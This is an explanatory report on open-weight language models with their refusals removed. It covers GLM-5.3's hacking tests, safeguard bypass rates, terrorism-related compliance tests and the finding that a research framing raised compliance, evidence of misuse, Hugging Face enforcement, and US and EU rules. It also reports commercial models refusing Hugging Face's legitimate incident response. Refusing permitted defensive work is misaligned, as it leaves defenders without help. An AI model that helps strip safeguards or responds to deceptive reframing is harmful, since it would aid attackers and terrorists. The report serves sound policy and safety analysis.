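GLM-5.3 is an attractive starting point because it is good at hacking. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

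The original GLM-5.3's safeguards were already weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. A modified copy therefore saves its users some trouble, but may not let them do much that they couldn't already do with the original. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the result.

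Selling access to a model has one advantage for public safety over distributing its weights. The seller keeps the usual controls over a hosted model, and a government can require the seller to use them.

### Tests with terrorism-related requests

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to counter terrorists' use of technology, tested 23 open-weight models and four closed ones in a pilot study in July 2026. Third parties had modified two of the open-weight models to remove refusals.

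The organisation had listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and the pilot covered 26 of them. The testers worded each request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's question. They gave each model one chance to answer and did not try to trick it. They also ran equivalent web searches to judge whether a reply added anything to what a competent person could find in a similar time.

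The models refused outright in 57% of nearly 2,500 replies. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. About a third of all replies, or roughly three-quarters of those that weren't outright refusals, gave more help than the web searches did. Changing a request's stated purpose from harm to research, without changing its technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

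The two modified models that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with 89% and 100% of requests. This confirms that refusal can disappear almost entirely in versions that anyone can download. The figures are a poor guide to modified models in general, because the organisation tested only two and chose them to represent the worst case.

The results for ordinary models make the added danger of modified ones harder to estimate. If an unmodified model helps with 42% of requests presented as research, someone willing to lie gains less from a modified model than the gap between 17% and 100% suggests. The gap also varies by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with around two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents, so removing refusals would change more for explosives.

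The organisation's director cautions that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and can make them work less well, but researchers have reported targeted removal of refusals from a trillion-parameter model.

### Evidence of use and harm

Software that relies on modified models gives some idea of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the automated removal tool appeared and coincided with easier ways to install modified models, so a shortage of new modified models probably wasn't what had held developers back.

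10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader category of content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. Most of the projects attracted little attention. The projects had about 11,600 "stars" (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or about seven each.

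Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about modified models on three underground forums, where users mainly wanted erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. WYSU reported that a member of one cybercrime forum asked how to get AI to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing safeguards. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack with explosives. These reports show interest in misuse and perhaps attempts at it, but none describes a completed crime that depended on a modified model.

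Download figures don't show how many people use modified models. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and the same user may download a model again for each new computer. One of the models that Lin and colleagues counted had over 19 million downloads, but it was an unmodified pretrained Mistral model.

The evidence of harm involving AI in general is firmer. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But the cases involved at least 11 tools, and the published totals don't separate modified models from ordinary ones. The totals also can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

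Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cited an analysis by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert sees this as a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of them, but the period is short. Victims may not know which model an attacker used, and cases often reach court months or years after the events.

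### Arguments over modified models

Security work provides the strongest practical argument for models that refuse less. Defenders have to study malicious code and test attacks on their own systems, and a model can misclassify this work as criminal. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face respond to an attack on its systems, and its staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). SiliconANGLE doesn't describe GLM-5.2 as modified, so the incident is better evidence for having open-weight models available than for removing their refusals.

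Li and colleagues' experiment on repairing software flaws also suggests that some defenders could avoid refusals by using ordinary wording instead of security language. Rewording requests is less practical if the work itself involves attack code.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told WYSU that police could also use modified models to simulate terrorist planning. The developer of the automated removal tool argues more broadly that a few companies currently decide what AI may discuss, and told WYSU that existing power structures will become permanent if only powerful people have unrestricted models. Test results can't settle this argument because it is about who should control information.

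Opponents accept that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that offering already modified models to everyone is a different matter. Easy access matters most for people who have a harmful aim but lack the skill or patience to modify a model. Hunter is also concerned that the cheerful encouragement some abliterated models give in response to violent plans could push an isolated person further.

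何 (2026) reported in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, believes the benefits don't justify the risks. Arditi, who led the research on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi wants research into ways of customising models without removing nearly every restriction. A security firm might then get a model that analyses malware but still refuses to help with biological weapons. If the model's weights were downloadable, the remaining refusals would need to resist tampering, and existing defences offer only limited resistance.

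### The hosting platform's rules

Hugging Face's policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It also bans content meant to produce malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't clearly break either rule, because the modified model may be meant for general use. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk of their content helping to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The policy also allows the company to act against other content, but gives no criteria for doing so, ConductAtlas notes.

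Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found other modified models from the same uploader still on the site, along with models that other people advertised for attacks. The company didn't answer questions about the difference in treatment.

Removing the original upload of a modified model has little effect once others have copied it. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other large platforms. However, copying is concentrated in fewer accounts than modification is. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so acting against them would affect more models than acting against three original uploaders. But compressing a model is routine, so others could take over. One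 of the three accounts disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs did not measure how availability changed afterwards.

### US and EU rules

In August 2026, the US government introduced a framework under which the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before release. It exempts open-source models, Wright reported, and no federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards. The framework therefore places no duty on someone who removes refusals from an open-weight model or sells access to the modified model, although criminal law still applies to how people use it.

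The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to open-weight models. It exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

People who modify a model are less likely to fall under these duties. European Commission guidelines published in 2025 generally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change used more than a third as much computing as the original training. Direction removal and the fine-tuning attacks that researchers have tested use far less. The threshold would therefore exclude nearly everyone who removes refusals, however much the change affects the model's behaviour.
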